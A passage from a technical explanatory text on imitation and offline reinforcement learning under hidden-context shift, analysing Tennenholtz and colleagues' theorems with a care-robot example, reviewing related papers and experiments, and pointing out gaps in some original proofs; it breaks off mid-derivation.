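Tennenholtz and colleagues would be overstating Theorem 2 if they took it to mean that all records of this kind are useless.

In the 2021 version, Tennenholtz and colleagues call imitation under these conditions impossible in the narrower sense that the learner cannot rule out a catastrophic policy. In their theorem, they prove only that indistinguishable pairs exist, not that every expert belongs to such a pair or that the other policy in the pair does badly under the true reward.

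Suppose the file contains only left starts, and both kinds of patient were present on the old ward. A carer who ever chose the right would have left some right starts in the file, so "always left" is the only deterministic policy that fits the records. The robot can copy it on any ward, even though all the assumptions of Theorem 2 hold.

Longer tasks fall in between. If dressing a patient takes ten equally important decisions and only two of them depend on the arm, the reversed policy gets the other eight right and earns 0.8. How much reward a mistake loses also matters. If starting on the wrong side only takes a little longer, the reversed policy might earn 0.9 instead of 0, but it is still catastrophic by definition because no policy earns less.

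An engineer worried about a context shift needs to know how often the best action depends on the missing variable and how harmful a wrong action would be. The file doesn't contain this information, but people who know the task can often provide it.

A little information about the old ward can also remove the ambiguity. One entry with the arm noted beside it would settle the two-patient example, since the carer treats all patients of one kind alike. Knowing which kind of patient was more common would also be enough. If most of the old patients had a weak left arm, the 70% of left starts must belong to them. With more contexts, a ranking from most to least common is enough, provided that each context has its own action and no two contexts are equally common. More entries without the arm noted would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

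### Why whole trajectories do not help here

When the context mix stays the same, you can use the sizes of the groups in the file to tell which trajectories belong to which patients. In the example with two decisions, first a sleeve and then a trouser leg, a file from the 70/30 ward contains 70% "left, left" and 30% "right, right".

On the new ward, pairing the groups by size gives the reversed policy, because the larger group in the file is "left, left" and the larger group of patients is the one without a weak left arm. That policy is now wrong in both decisions for every patient.

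Longer trajectories don't change this. Let $\sigma$ be any relabeling of the contexts, such as a swap of *weak left arm* and *other*. Define a relabeled expert and a relabeled mix by

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s,x) = \pi^*(a \mid s,\sigma(x)), \qquad \tilde\rho(x) = \rho_e(\sigma(x)).$$

If neither the transitions nor the starting state depends on the context, the probability of a trajectory under the relabeled pair is

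$$\sum_x \rho_e(\sigma(x))\, \nu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t,\sigma(x)) = P^*(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_H).$$

The two sides are equal because $\sigma$ permutes the contexts, so both sums have the same terms in a different order. Every trajectory, however long, therefore has the same probability under both explanations. Theorem 2 concerns only occupancies, but under these conditions a learner that compares whole trajectories faces the same ambiguity.

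The condition on the starting state is easy to overlook because Theorem 2 mentions only the transitions, and its proof uses a single state, so the starting state cannot reveal anything. But the contextual MDP allows the starting state to depend on the context. Suppose patients with a weak left arm always begin seated, the others begin standing, and the file records their posture. The file then shows that the carer started on the left with seated patients, and the robot can see that seated patients are the ones with a weak left arm. The robot can therefore infer the context from the recorded posture, even though the file does not record the context itself.

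Transitions that depend on the context can also break the tie. Sleeves catch at the earlier rates of 10% for starts on the suitable side and 60% for starts on the other. If the file records each catch, then 70% left starts and 10% catches fit only the expert's policy on a ward where 70% of patients had a weak left arm.

An ordinary occupancy-matching program would still get this wrong. It calculates the share of the file that falls into each of the four combinations of side and catch, then looks for the policy that comes closest to producing the same shares on the new ward.

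| Policy | Left, no catch | Left, catch | Right, no catch | Right, catch | Distance from the file | Value on the new ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.03 | | |
| Expert's | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

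"Always left" is slightly closer than the expert's policy, so the program would choose it and earn 0.3. The records contain enough information to identify the expert, but the program assumes that the old ward had the same mix as the new one. To use that information, it would have to treat the old mix as unknown and search for a policy and a mix that together explain the records.

### The recommender experiment

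Tennenholtz and colleagues tested imitation under context shift in RecSim's Interest Evolution environment, which simulates a user who repeatedly returns to a recommender system. One part of the simulator generates documents, another generates users, and a third determines which documents a user chooses, based on the documents and the user's features. These features can include interests, personality, demographics and visit frequency. Apart from the shift, the setup matched their test with an unchanged mix: ten documents at a time, 20 user features, 100 expert trajectories and no reward.

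The features came from Beta distributions, which produce numbers between 0 and 1. For the expert records, feature $i$, numbered from 0 to 19, followed $\text{Beta}(\alpha_i, 4)$ with $\alpha_i = 1.5 + \frac{8.5}{19}i$. A larger $\alpha_i$ moves the feature closer to 1, so the early features tended to be low and the late ones high. In the learner's environment, the parameter was

$$\alpha_i = (1-\beta)\left(1.5 + \tfrac{8.5}{19}i\right) + \beta\left(10 - \tfrac{8.5}{19}i\right),$$

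where $\beta$ set the strength of the shift. The average values of three of the features show what this does.

| Feature | Expert records ($\beta = 0$) | Halfway ($\beta = 0.5$) | Mirrored ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

At $\beta = 1$, feature 0 has the distribution that feature 19 had in the records, feature 1 has that of feature 18, and so on. The shift is a relabeling, like the change from a 70/30 ward to a 30/70 ward. If a policy received the features in reverse order, its input population would look exactly like the expert's.

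The learner's score, averaged over five runs, fell from the optimum as $\beta$ increased, and with the mirrored distribution the learner ended with a catastrophic policy. That policy was still optimal by the learner's own measure of success, so monitoring the training by that measure would not have revealed the failure.

The two-patient example shows how training can improve the match while harming the patients. Suppose the robot first tosses a coin for each patient on the 30% ward, so it starts on the left with half of them. Its mismatch with the file is 0.2, and its value is 0.5. The robot then adjusts $q_1$ and $q_2$ by gradient descent on the squared mismatch, taking small steps in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. It ends up starting on the left with about 60% of weak-left patients and 74% of the others. The mismatch is now 0, but the value has fallen to 0.36.

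Testing on expert trajectories held back from training would not catch this error. Those trajectories also come from the old ward, so the wrong explanation fits them just as well. The engineer needs a check from outside the records, such as watching whether the robot's patients get dressed.

The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a simulator much richer than a one-decision example, but not how often it happens. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose the Beta distributions to produce severe shifts and emphasize that they are not necessarily realistic. The simulator originally drew its users from a uniform distribution. If the features are independent and uniform on the same range, reversing their order doesn't change the distribution, so the mirrored shift would have had no effect. The ambiguity could then arise without any shift, as on the 50/50 ward.

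RecSim also may not satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 2. A user's choice of document depends on the user's features, so if the state records those choices, the transitions depend on the context. In that case, the records may have contained clues about the context that the learner failed to use. The experiment tested only one matching method, so it doesn't show whether any method could have succeeded.

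### When the reward does not depend on the context

Theorem 2 relies on a reward that changes with the context. In many tasks, though, the missing variable affects only how to reach a goal. For example, a delivery robot should reach the same door whichever corridors are closed that day. For such tasks, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if every context in the learner's environment also has positive probability in the records, and $r(s,a,x) = r(s,a,x')$ for all contexts, then every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal, however much the mix has changed. This result is Theorem 3 in the 2021 version of their paper, which was later published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022.

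The proof starts with a policy $\pi_0$ from the ambiguity set. Because the reward depends only on state and action, equal occupancy gives equal value:

$$v(\pi_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_0}_{\rho_o}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is what the expert earned in the records. Because the expert was optimal, it is also the most that any policy could earn under the mix $\rho_e$. The proof concludes that $\pi_0$ is optimal under $\rho_e$, then applies a lemma that a policy optimal under $\rho_e$ is also optimal under $\rho_o$. The lemma is correct because a policy that sees the context can choose separately in each one, so if it is optimal on average over a mix, it must be optimal in every context with positive probability in that mix.

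The gap is in the step before the lemma. The equation gives the value of $\pi_0$ only under the learner's mix $\rho_o$, so it cannot show that $\pi_0$ is optimal under $\rho_e$. A small example shows that the conclusion can fail. It has three contexts, one decision, and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | reaches the goal | reaches the goal | does not |
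| Action $b$ | does not | does not | does not |
| Expert's choice | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| Share in the records | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share where the learner acts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In half of the records the expert chooses $a$ and reaches the goal, and in the other half the expert chooses $b$ and does not. Under the learner's context mix, a policy that chooses $a$ in context 1 and $b$ in context 2 produces the same actions and outcomes in the same proportions, so it matches the records exactly and earns 0.5. The expert's own policy would reach the goal every time under that mix and earn 1, but it would not match the records. Under the mix in the records, the matching policy would reach the goal only a quarter of the time, compared with half for the expert, so it is not optimal there either.

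This example satisfies all the stated assumptions, including the one that the records cover every context the learner meets. It does not depend on the expert being indifferent between the actions in context 3. If $a$ led to a penalty there, $b$ would be strictly better and the records would stay the same. Context 3 could also occur where the learner acts. If contexts 1, 2 and 3 had shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a policy that chooses $a$ only in context 1 would still match the records and earn 0.5, while the expert's policy would earn 0.9.

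The equation proves that a matching policy earns exactly as much in the learner's setting as the expert earned in the records. If the expert worked under difficult conditions and succeeded half the time, a learner that matches the records also succeeds half the time, even if its own conditions are easy. This guarantee is useful because it rules out the total failure seen in the 30% ward whenever the expert did reasonably well. But the matching policy falls short of the optimum by the difference between what an optimal policy can earn under the two context mixes.

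If the mix has not changed, that difference is zero and Theorem 3 holds. The theorem also holds under any shift if an optimal policy gets the same reward in every context. For example, if the delivery robot can always reach the door despite closed corridors, and longer routes carry no penalty, then a robot that matches an expert who always arrived will always arrive too.

If the records come from easier conditions than the learner's, no policy matches them. If we swap the mixes in the last variant, the expert meets the three contexts with shares 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the learner meets them with shares 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The expert reaches the goal in 90% of the records, but no policy can reach it more than half the time under the learner's mix, so the ambiguity set is empty. Theorem 3 is then true but applies to no policy the learner could use. A program that looks for the closest match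 will still return a policy, but that policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### The four-rooms test

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested Theorem 3 on a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. An agent moves left, right, up or down unless an obstacle blocks it. It earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for reaching a mine, and either ends the episode. The state is the agent's position. The context is the wall layout and the positions of the goal and the mine.

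The expert was an agent trained with all of this information. The learner saw the walls in its own episodes, but the expert records didn't include them. It used the search procedure for the ambiguity set, both when the walls had the same distribution as in the records and when they had a different one. The distributions of the goal and the mine stayed the same. Over five runs, the learner did about equally well with and without the shift.

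The learner must know where the walls are to cross the grid, but it can see them when it acts. It needs the records only to learn where to go, and the walls do not affect that.

The test supports the theorem in the setting where the repaired argument also predicts success. If the agent can reach the goal in every layout, the expert earns nearly the same wherever the walls are. Discounting makes longer routes worth slightly less, so the expert's return may differ a little between the two mixes, but not enough to make a matching policy do much worse than the expert. The positions of the goal and the mine change the reward, so if the records left them out as well as the walls, the reward depended on hidden information and Theorem 3 does not strictly apply.

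A harder test would include layouts where walls seal off the goal, with these layouts common in the records but rare where the learner acts. Going by the three-context example, some policies would then match the records but fail to reach goals that aren't sealed off.

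## Setting bounds when the change in context is limited

The robot failed on the 30% ward after a large drop, from 70% to 30%, in the share of patients with a weak left arm. An engineer may have good reason to think that two wards differ by less than that. *Sensitivity analysis*, a standard tool in causal inference, starts from such a belief. The analyst assumes a limit on how much a hidden variable can distort the data, works out which conclusions still hold, and then loosens the limit to see when they fail.

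Tennenholtz and colleagues place the limit on odds. A context with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$, and they assume a number $\Gamma \ge 1$ such that, for every context in the records,

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \ \le\ \frac{\rho_o(x)\,/\,(1-\rho_o(x))}{\rho_e(x)\,/\,(1-\rho_e(x))} \ \le\ \Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the two mixes are the same. A drop from 70% to 30% changes the odds from 7/3 to 3/7, which requires a $\Gamma$ of at least 49/9, or about 5.4.

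### The widened ambiguity set

After a shift, the expert's own policy may no longer match the file, so the original ambiguity set can leave it out. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\Upsilon^{\delta}_{\pi^*} = \Big\{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{det}} : \big|d^{\pi'}_{\rho_o}(s,a) - d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\big| < \delta\ \text{ for all } s, a\Big\}.$$

Their Theorem 5 states that if the limit $\Gamma$ holds, the expert's policy belongs to this set with $\delta = \Gamma - 1$. (At $\Gamma = 1$, the set is empty unless "less than" is read as "at most".) The proof uses the fact that no context can become more than $\Gamma$ times as common as it was. The occupancy of a state-action pair is an average over contexts, so it can rise by at most $\Gamma - 1$, and a similar argument limits how far it can fall.

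With $\Gamma = 1.2$, the expert's occupancies on the new ward can differ from those in the file by up to 0.2. With $\Gamma = 2$, they can differ by up to 1, so the theorem imposes no constraint, because occupancies always lie between 0 and 1. Yet $\Gamma = 2$ is a fairly modest shift, such as a context's frequency rising from 50% to 67%.

The same assumption supports a tighter bound. Let $m$ be the total share, in the records, of the contexts that became rarer. Their share can fall by at most $m(1 - 1/\Gamma)$, and the share of the other contexts can rise by at most $(1-m)(\Gamma - 1)$. The fall must equal the rise, so neither can exceed the smaller of these limits. The smaller limit is largest when $m = \Gamma/(\Gamma+1)$, where both limits equal $(\Gamma-1)/(\Gamma+1)$. No occupancy can therefore change by more than this amount if both mixes cover the same contexts.

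| $\Gamma$ | Possible new share of a context that had 50% | Tolerance in Theorem 5 | Tighter tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 2 | 0.50 |

The difference matters on a ward where 60% of patients have a weak left arm. The file contains 70% left starts, but the expert's policy would produce 60%. With $\Gamma = 1.6$, the tolerance in Theorem 5 is 0.6, which admits the expert's policy, the reversed policy and "always left". The tighter tolerance is 0.23 and admits only the expert's policy.

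In a problem this small, the engineer can also skip the tolerance and work out which old mix would make each policy fit the file. The expert's policy fits if 70% of patients in the old ward had weak left arms, which gives an odds ratio of 1.56 between the two wards. The reversed policy fits if 30% did, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Any limit on the odds ratio from 1.56 up to just below 3.5 therefore leaves only the expert's policy.

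A limit that is too low can do harm. On the 30% ward, the reversed policy fits the file with no shift, while the expert's policy fits only if $\Gamma$ is at least 5.4. An engineer who checks old mixes this way and assumes a limit of 3 will reject the expert's policy and keep the reversed one, which is catastrophic.

Even with a correct limit, Theorem 5 guarantees only that the set contains the expert's policy, and does not bound how badly the other policies in the set perform. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest adding random noise of up to $\Gamma - 1$ to the recorded occupancies, running their search procedure for a fixed number of rounds, and picking a robust policy from the resulting list. They do not prove a bound on that policy's value.

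### Rewards that depend slightly on the context

Theorem 6 concerns the size of the context's effect on the reward. Suppose there is a reward $r_0(s,a)$ that ignores the context and always lies within $\epsilon(x)$ of the true reward $r(s,a,x)$. The theorem states that every policy $\pi_0$ in the original ambiguity set satisfies

$$v(\pi_0) \ \ge\ v(\pi^*) - \sum_x \rho_o(x)\,\epsilon(x) - \sum_x \rho_e(x)\,\epsilon(x).$$

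If $\epsilon$ is the same in every context, a matching policy loses at most $2\epsilon$. Suppose a start on the wrong side only slows the robot down and earns 0.9 instead of 1. Then $r_0 = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, so the loss is at most 0.1, which is exactly what the reversed policy loses. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, so the bound is 1 and therefore useless.

Theorem 6 inherits the gap in the proof of Theorem 3, which treats what the expert earned in the records as what the expert's policy would earn under the learner's mix. The earlier three-context example is also a counterexample to Theorem 6. In that example $\epsilon = 0$, so the theorem implies no loss, but the matching policy earns only half as much as the expert's would. The proof does show that a matching policy earns within $2\epsilon$ of what the expert earned in the records.

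A limit on the shift can close the gap. The value of the expert's policy within each context is between 0 and 1, so its average value can change by at most $(\Gamma-1)/(\Gamma+1)$ between the two mixes. For a constant $\epsilon$, this gives

$$v(\pi_0) \ \ge\ v(\pi^*) - 2\epsilon - \frac{\Gamma-1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\Gamma = 1.2$, the guaranteed maximum loss is 0.19 instead of 0.1.

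### Reconstructing the context

In arrangement A, the learner sees the context in its own episodes, so it can check how well a trajectory reveals the context. If trajectories nearly reveal it there and the shift is limited, they nearly reveal it in the records too. For a given policy, the probability of a trajectory within a context is the same in both places, and only the context mix differs. With two contexts, Bayes' rule therefore gives

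$$\frac{P_{\rho_e}(x \mid \tau)}{1-P_{\rho_e}(x \mid \tau)} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{P_{\rho_o}(x \mid \tau)}{1-P_{\rho_o}(x \mid \tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory. Suppose it identifies the context with 99% certainty online, which is odds of 99 to 1. With $\Gamma = 3$, the odds in the records are at least 33 to 1, or about 97%.

The guarantee is weaker with more than two contexts, because the true context may have become rarer by a factor of up to $\Gamma$ while its closest rival became more common by the same factor. The odds can then shrink by a factor of $\Gamma^2$. With $\Gamma = 3$, a probability of 99% online guarantees only odds of 11 to 1, or about 92%.

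Tennenholtz and colleagues derive their version differently, and their derivation has two problems that the odds argument avoids. First, to reconstruct the context with probability $1-\eta$, they require an online certainty of $(1-\eta)(\rho_o(x) + \Gamma(1-\rho_o(x)))$, capped at 1. For two equally common contexts and $\Gamma = 3$, reconstructing the context with any probability above 1/2 would then require complete certainty online. Second, they assume that a trajectory's overall probability is the same under both mixes, which is not true in general.

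The engineer still has to know which policy to use in the calculation. A left start means a weak left arm if the carer followed the expert's rule, and the opposite if the carer followed the reversed rule. Each rule gives a certain answer, but the answers contradict each other. Reconstruction therefore requires every candidate policy to give the same context. Tennenholtz and colleagues require only that each candidate make *some* context nearly certain, so their condition can hold even when reconstruction is impossible.

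Evidence from the transitions can do this. Suppose sleeves catch at the earlier rates, 10% on the suitable side and 60% on the other, and each episode contains six starts. If the robot starts on the left six times without a catch, the odds of a weak left arm rise by a factor of $(0.9/0.4)^6$, or about 130. On a 50/50 ward, the probability of a weak left arm is then over 99%. With $\Gamma = 3$, the absence of catches in a similar recorded episode still favors a weak left arm by at least 43 to 1. Many such episodes would also rule out the reversed rule, because under it a patient started on the left would have six starts without a catch only 0.4% of the time.

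Once the records have labels, the engineer can use ordinary cloning instead of matching occupancies. A few wrong labels do little harm if the expert always acted the same way in the same situation, because the most common action under each label is still the right one.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

Many logs include rewards, such as whether a treatment worked. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses them to find a policy without further interaction with the environment. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) studies logs that omit the context when the learner will not see it either, as in arrangement B, and assumes no context shift. An action can look misleadingly good in these logs because the expert reserved it for the patients it suited.

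Suppose a log shows that carers started on the left with half the patients and on the right with the rest, and that 80% of starts on each side went well. Two models fit this log. In the first, either side works for 80% of patients. In the second, half the patients are suited to a left start and half to a right start, the carers always chose the suitable side, and the wrong side works only 20% of the time. A robot that cannot see the arm and always starts on the left succeeds 80% of the time in the first model and 50% in the second. More data of the same kind would not show which model is right.

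Pace and colleagues call this disagreement *delphic uncertainty* and measure it by the variance of a policy's estimated value across models that fit the data. They separate it from variance due to chance in the environment and from variance due to limited data. Their method subtracts $\lambda$ times the delphic variance from the value estimates used in learning. In the example, the variance is 0.0225. With $\lambda = 5$, the estimate for a left start drops from 0.8 to 0.69, and the robot would call a nurse instead if that worked 70% of the time in both models.

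In practice, the method uses 10 to 15 neural models that make different assumptions about the hidden variable, including how many dimensions it has. These are only a sample of the models that could fit the data, so they may not include the one that matters. The penalty makes the policy more cautious but does not guarantee its value.

The method was first tested on a simulation of sepsis treatment. The policy that produced the data had access to each patient's diabetes status, but the data did not include it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the delphic method scored 54.9, compared with 38.5 for behavioral cloning and 31.1 for conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions rare in the data. A learner that could practice in the simulator scored 67.8. How the penalty was applied mattered a good deal, since a variant that excluded actions above an uncertainty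 threshold scored only 24.6.

The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive care admissions in Bern, Switzerland. Pace and colleagues hid some recorded variables from the learner, then used those variables to estimate how well each policy would have done. They also write $\Gamma$ for the strength of the confounding, but define it as the largest factor by which the probability of an action changes between two contexts.

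| Hidden variables | Action-probability ratio | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The method helped when the hidden variables strongly affected treatment and made little difference otherwise. These scores are estimates from old records, and anything the hospital never recorded could bias them. Six clinicians also ranked treatment choices for 45 synthetic patient histories without knowing which method had produced each choice. They preferred the delphic choices to the cloned ones when much of the context was missing, and preferred the cloned ones when they could see more of it.

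### Combining logs from different places

Pace and colleagues assume that the policy will be used in the same population that produced the log. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method uses two logs, each from a setting that shares a different part of its workings with the setting where the policy will be used.

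Suppose success depends on the starting side and on whether the patient is tired, and the choice of side doesn't affect tiredness. On ward 1, half the patients are tired, and left starts work for 90% of rested patients and 50% of tired ones. These two success rates will be the same on the new ward. Ward 2 uses different garments, so its success rates don't carry over, but 80% of its patients are tired, the same as on the new ward. Combining ward 1's success rates with ward 2's share of tired patients gives $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$ for left starts on the new ward, compared with 0.70 on ward 1.

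Hidden variables can distort the success rates from ward 1. Liao and colleagues correct for this with *instruments*, recorded variables that influence the action or the patient's tiredness but are unrelated to the hidden causes and affect the result in no other way. A staff rota might be one, if left-handed carers tend to start on the left and the hospital assigns shifts without regard to patients. The method looks for a reward function $h$ whose errors average zero at every value of the instruments $Z$:

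$$\mathbb{E}^{(1)}\big[h(W,A,X) - Y \mid Z\big] = 0.$$

Here $W$ is tiredness, $A$ is the action, $X$ is the information available to the policy and $Y$ is the reward. The superscript marks an average over ward 1. The instruments must vary enough that only one function $h$ satisfies the condition. Averaging $h$ over the tiredness on ward 2 then gives the expected reward there. To allow for limited data, the method considers every reward estimate that fits nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose lowest value across those estimates is highest.

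Liao and colleagues tested this on simulated data where they knew the right answer. In a one-decision task, the typical error in the estimated rewards fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. The error leveled off near 0.30 without the instruments and near 0.31 with simple pooling of the two logs. In a five-step task, the gap to the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 trajectories per source to 0.005 with 32,000, but with pooling it stayed near 0.44.

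The simulations satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so they don't show how often real logs satisfy them. The method does not need a limit $\Gamma$, but the analyst must know which parts of each setting carry over and must have valid instruments. The carer's file, which lists only the side chosen, has neither rewards nor instruments.

### Choosing the limit

$\Gamma$ cannot be calculated from the records, because it compares the new mix of patients with the old mix, which the records do not include. If 30% of patients in the new ward have weak left arms, the records are consistent with an old ward where the share was 70%, which makes $\Gamma$ 5.4, and with one where it was also 30%, which makes $\Gamma$ 1.

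An analyst can get a rough figure from variables whose mix is known in both places. If age groups and diagnoses differ between two wards by odds ratios of up to 2, the analyst might guess that the missing variable differs by a similar amount. Pace and colleagues similarly hid recorded variables to see how strongly each one had influenced treatment. Their ratios ranged from 1.2 for intoxication to 48.2 for age, so the answer depends heavily on the variable chosen. These ratios describe action probabilities, though, so they cannot be used as $\Gamma$ in Theorem 5.

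The benchmark should also cover combinations of variables, since a context includes all the missing ones at once. In the simulation of robot care that Tennenholtz and colleagues used, 30% of patients were men by default and 80% were men in one shifted population, an odds ratio of 9.3. The share of patients with tremor rose from 20% to 70%, also a ratio of 9.3. For men with tremor, the ratio was about 20. Body mass followed bell curves with different centers and spreads, so the ratio grows without limit in the tails and no finite $\Gamma$ holds. The assumption works best when there are only a few distinct contexts.

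An analyst can also work backward from the decision. On the ward where 60% of patients have a weak left arm, the expert's policy is the only one consistent with the file until $\Gamma$ reaches 3.5. At that value, only 30% of patients on the old ward would have had a weak left arm. The analyst can then ask the old ward's staff whether fewer than a third of their patients had one, which is much easier to answer than a question about odds ratios.

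## Combining the records with reward by corrective trajectory sampling

The engineer doesn't have to guess how much two wards differ if the robot can find out how well it is doing. Suppose a nurse on the new ward scores each start with the same reward of 1 or 0 as before, and the robot receives that reward. Since it can also see the patient's arm, it could ignore the old file and learn by trial and error. But the file can speed up learning. In a task with many steps, a learner that starts out acting at random may go a long time without earning any reward, and the records show where a competent carer spends time. The learner has to use the records without repeating the failure that a shifted mix causes when there is no reward.

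### How a plain penalty misleads

An obvious approach is to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the records. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this Problem P1:

$$\max_{\pi}\ v(\pi) - \lambda\, D_f\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}\,\|\,d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}\big).$$

Here $D_f$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the weight of that difference. If the context mix has not changed, the expert's policy has no penalty and the highest value, so it solves P1.

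Suppose the file has 70% left starts, 30% of patients on the ward have a weak left arm, and $D_f$ is the total variation distance. Then $D_f$ is the gap between the robot's left share and 70%. The expert's policy has a value of 1, but its left share is 30%, so its penalty is $0.4\lambda$. The robot can close the gap by starting on the left with some patients who need a right start. Each percentage point of patients it switches lowers its value by 0.01 and its penalty by $0.01\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, switching is worthwhile until the left share reaches 70%. The robot then starts on the left with four in seven of the patients who do not have a weak left arm, and its value is 0.6.

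| Policy on the 30% ward | Left share | Value | Distance from the file | Value minus penalty, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Left for weak-left patients and 4/7 of the others | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reversed | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Among deterministic policies, the expert's scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches 2.5. Above that, the reversed policy, which earns no reward, scores highest, even though the robot receives the true reward throughout.

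A small enough $\lambda$ does no harm here, but how small it must be depends on the task. If a start on the wrong side earned 0.9 instead of 0, each switched point would lose only 0.001, and the penalty would outweigh this loss at $\lambda = 0.1$.

### Divergences that a program can estimate

Total variation belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. Each member comes from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$:

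$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z q(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right).$$

The formula compares $p$ with $q$ through their ratio. If the two distributions are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. The table gives three members and their values when the learner starts on the left 30% of the time and 70% of the starts in the file are on the left.

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Value in the example |
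|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.40 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t\log t$ | 0.34 |
| Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.76 |

In a large task nobody can list the occupancy of every state-action pair, but a program can draw samples from the learner's episodes and from the records. Samples are enough because every f-divergence also has a *variational form*,

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sup_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[f^*(g(z))], \qquad f^*(y) = \sup_t\,\{ty - f(t)\}.$$

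The function $g$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. Researchers call it a *discriminator* because the best $g$ is high for pairs that the learner visits more often than they appear in the records, and low for pairs it visits less often. Both expectations are averages over samples, so $g$ can be a neural network trained by gradient steps.

For the chi-squared divergence, $f^*(y) = y + y^2/4$ and the best discriminator is $g = 2(p/q - 1)$. In the example, $g(\text{left}) = -1.14$ and $g(\text{right}) = 2.67$, and substituting them into the variational form gives 0.76 again.

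The discriminator also lets the program include the penalty in the reward by training the robot on $r - \lambda g$. If $\lambda = 1$ and a patient needs a right start, starting on the right earns $1 - 2.67 = -1.67$, while starting on the left earns $0 + 1.14 = 1.14$, so the robot learns to start on the wrong side.

### Letting the expert's context mix vary

Problem P2 of Tennenholtz and colleagues compares the learner with the expert under whichever context mix makes the difference smallest:

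$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = v(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho}\, D_f\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}\,\|\,d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}\big).$$

It takes two lines to show that the optimal policy has no penalty and solves the problem:

1. $J(\pi^*) = v(\pi^*)$, because choosing $\rho = \rho_o$ makes the two occupancies equal.
2. $J(\pi) \le v(\pi) \le v(\pi^*)$ for every policy $\pi$, because a divergence is never negative.

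The result holds for every $\lambda$ and every shift. The second line also shows that any other solution of P2 is optimal, and that a policy whose $J$ is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum has a value within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

The formula for P2 printed in the 2021 version of the paper includes the discriminator, with the signs of its terms reversed and a single minimum over $\rho$ and $g$. For the chi-squared divergence, the expression being minimized is unbounded below. The form above instead follows the paper's text, where the mix is chosen to minimize the divergence.

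The expert's optimality matters only in the last step of the second line. If the expert was imperfect, $J$ at the expert's policy still equals that policy's value, so any solution of P2 earns at least what the expert would have earned on the new ward. The solution may earn less than the optimum, because the penalty can keep the learner from taking actions the expert should have taken.

The minimum has to range over contexts that occur in the records. Under the coverage assumption, $\rho_o$ is in that range. Without that assumption, the corrected penalty can make the learned policy much worse. Suppose every patient on the old ward had a weak left arm, so the records contain only left starts. No reweighting of them produces a right start. On the 30% ward, with total variation and $\lambda$ above 1, the robot would start on the left with everyone and earn 0.3, although it would have learned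 to earn 1 from the reward alone. With the KL or chi-squared divergence, a policy that ever starts on the right has an infinite penalty.

### Weights on trajectories instead of contexts

The learner cannot reweight the contexts directly, because the file does not show them. Proposition 2 of Tennenholtz and colleagues lets it put weights on the recorded trajectories instead. For the minimizing mix $\rho$, there are weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

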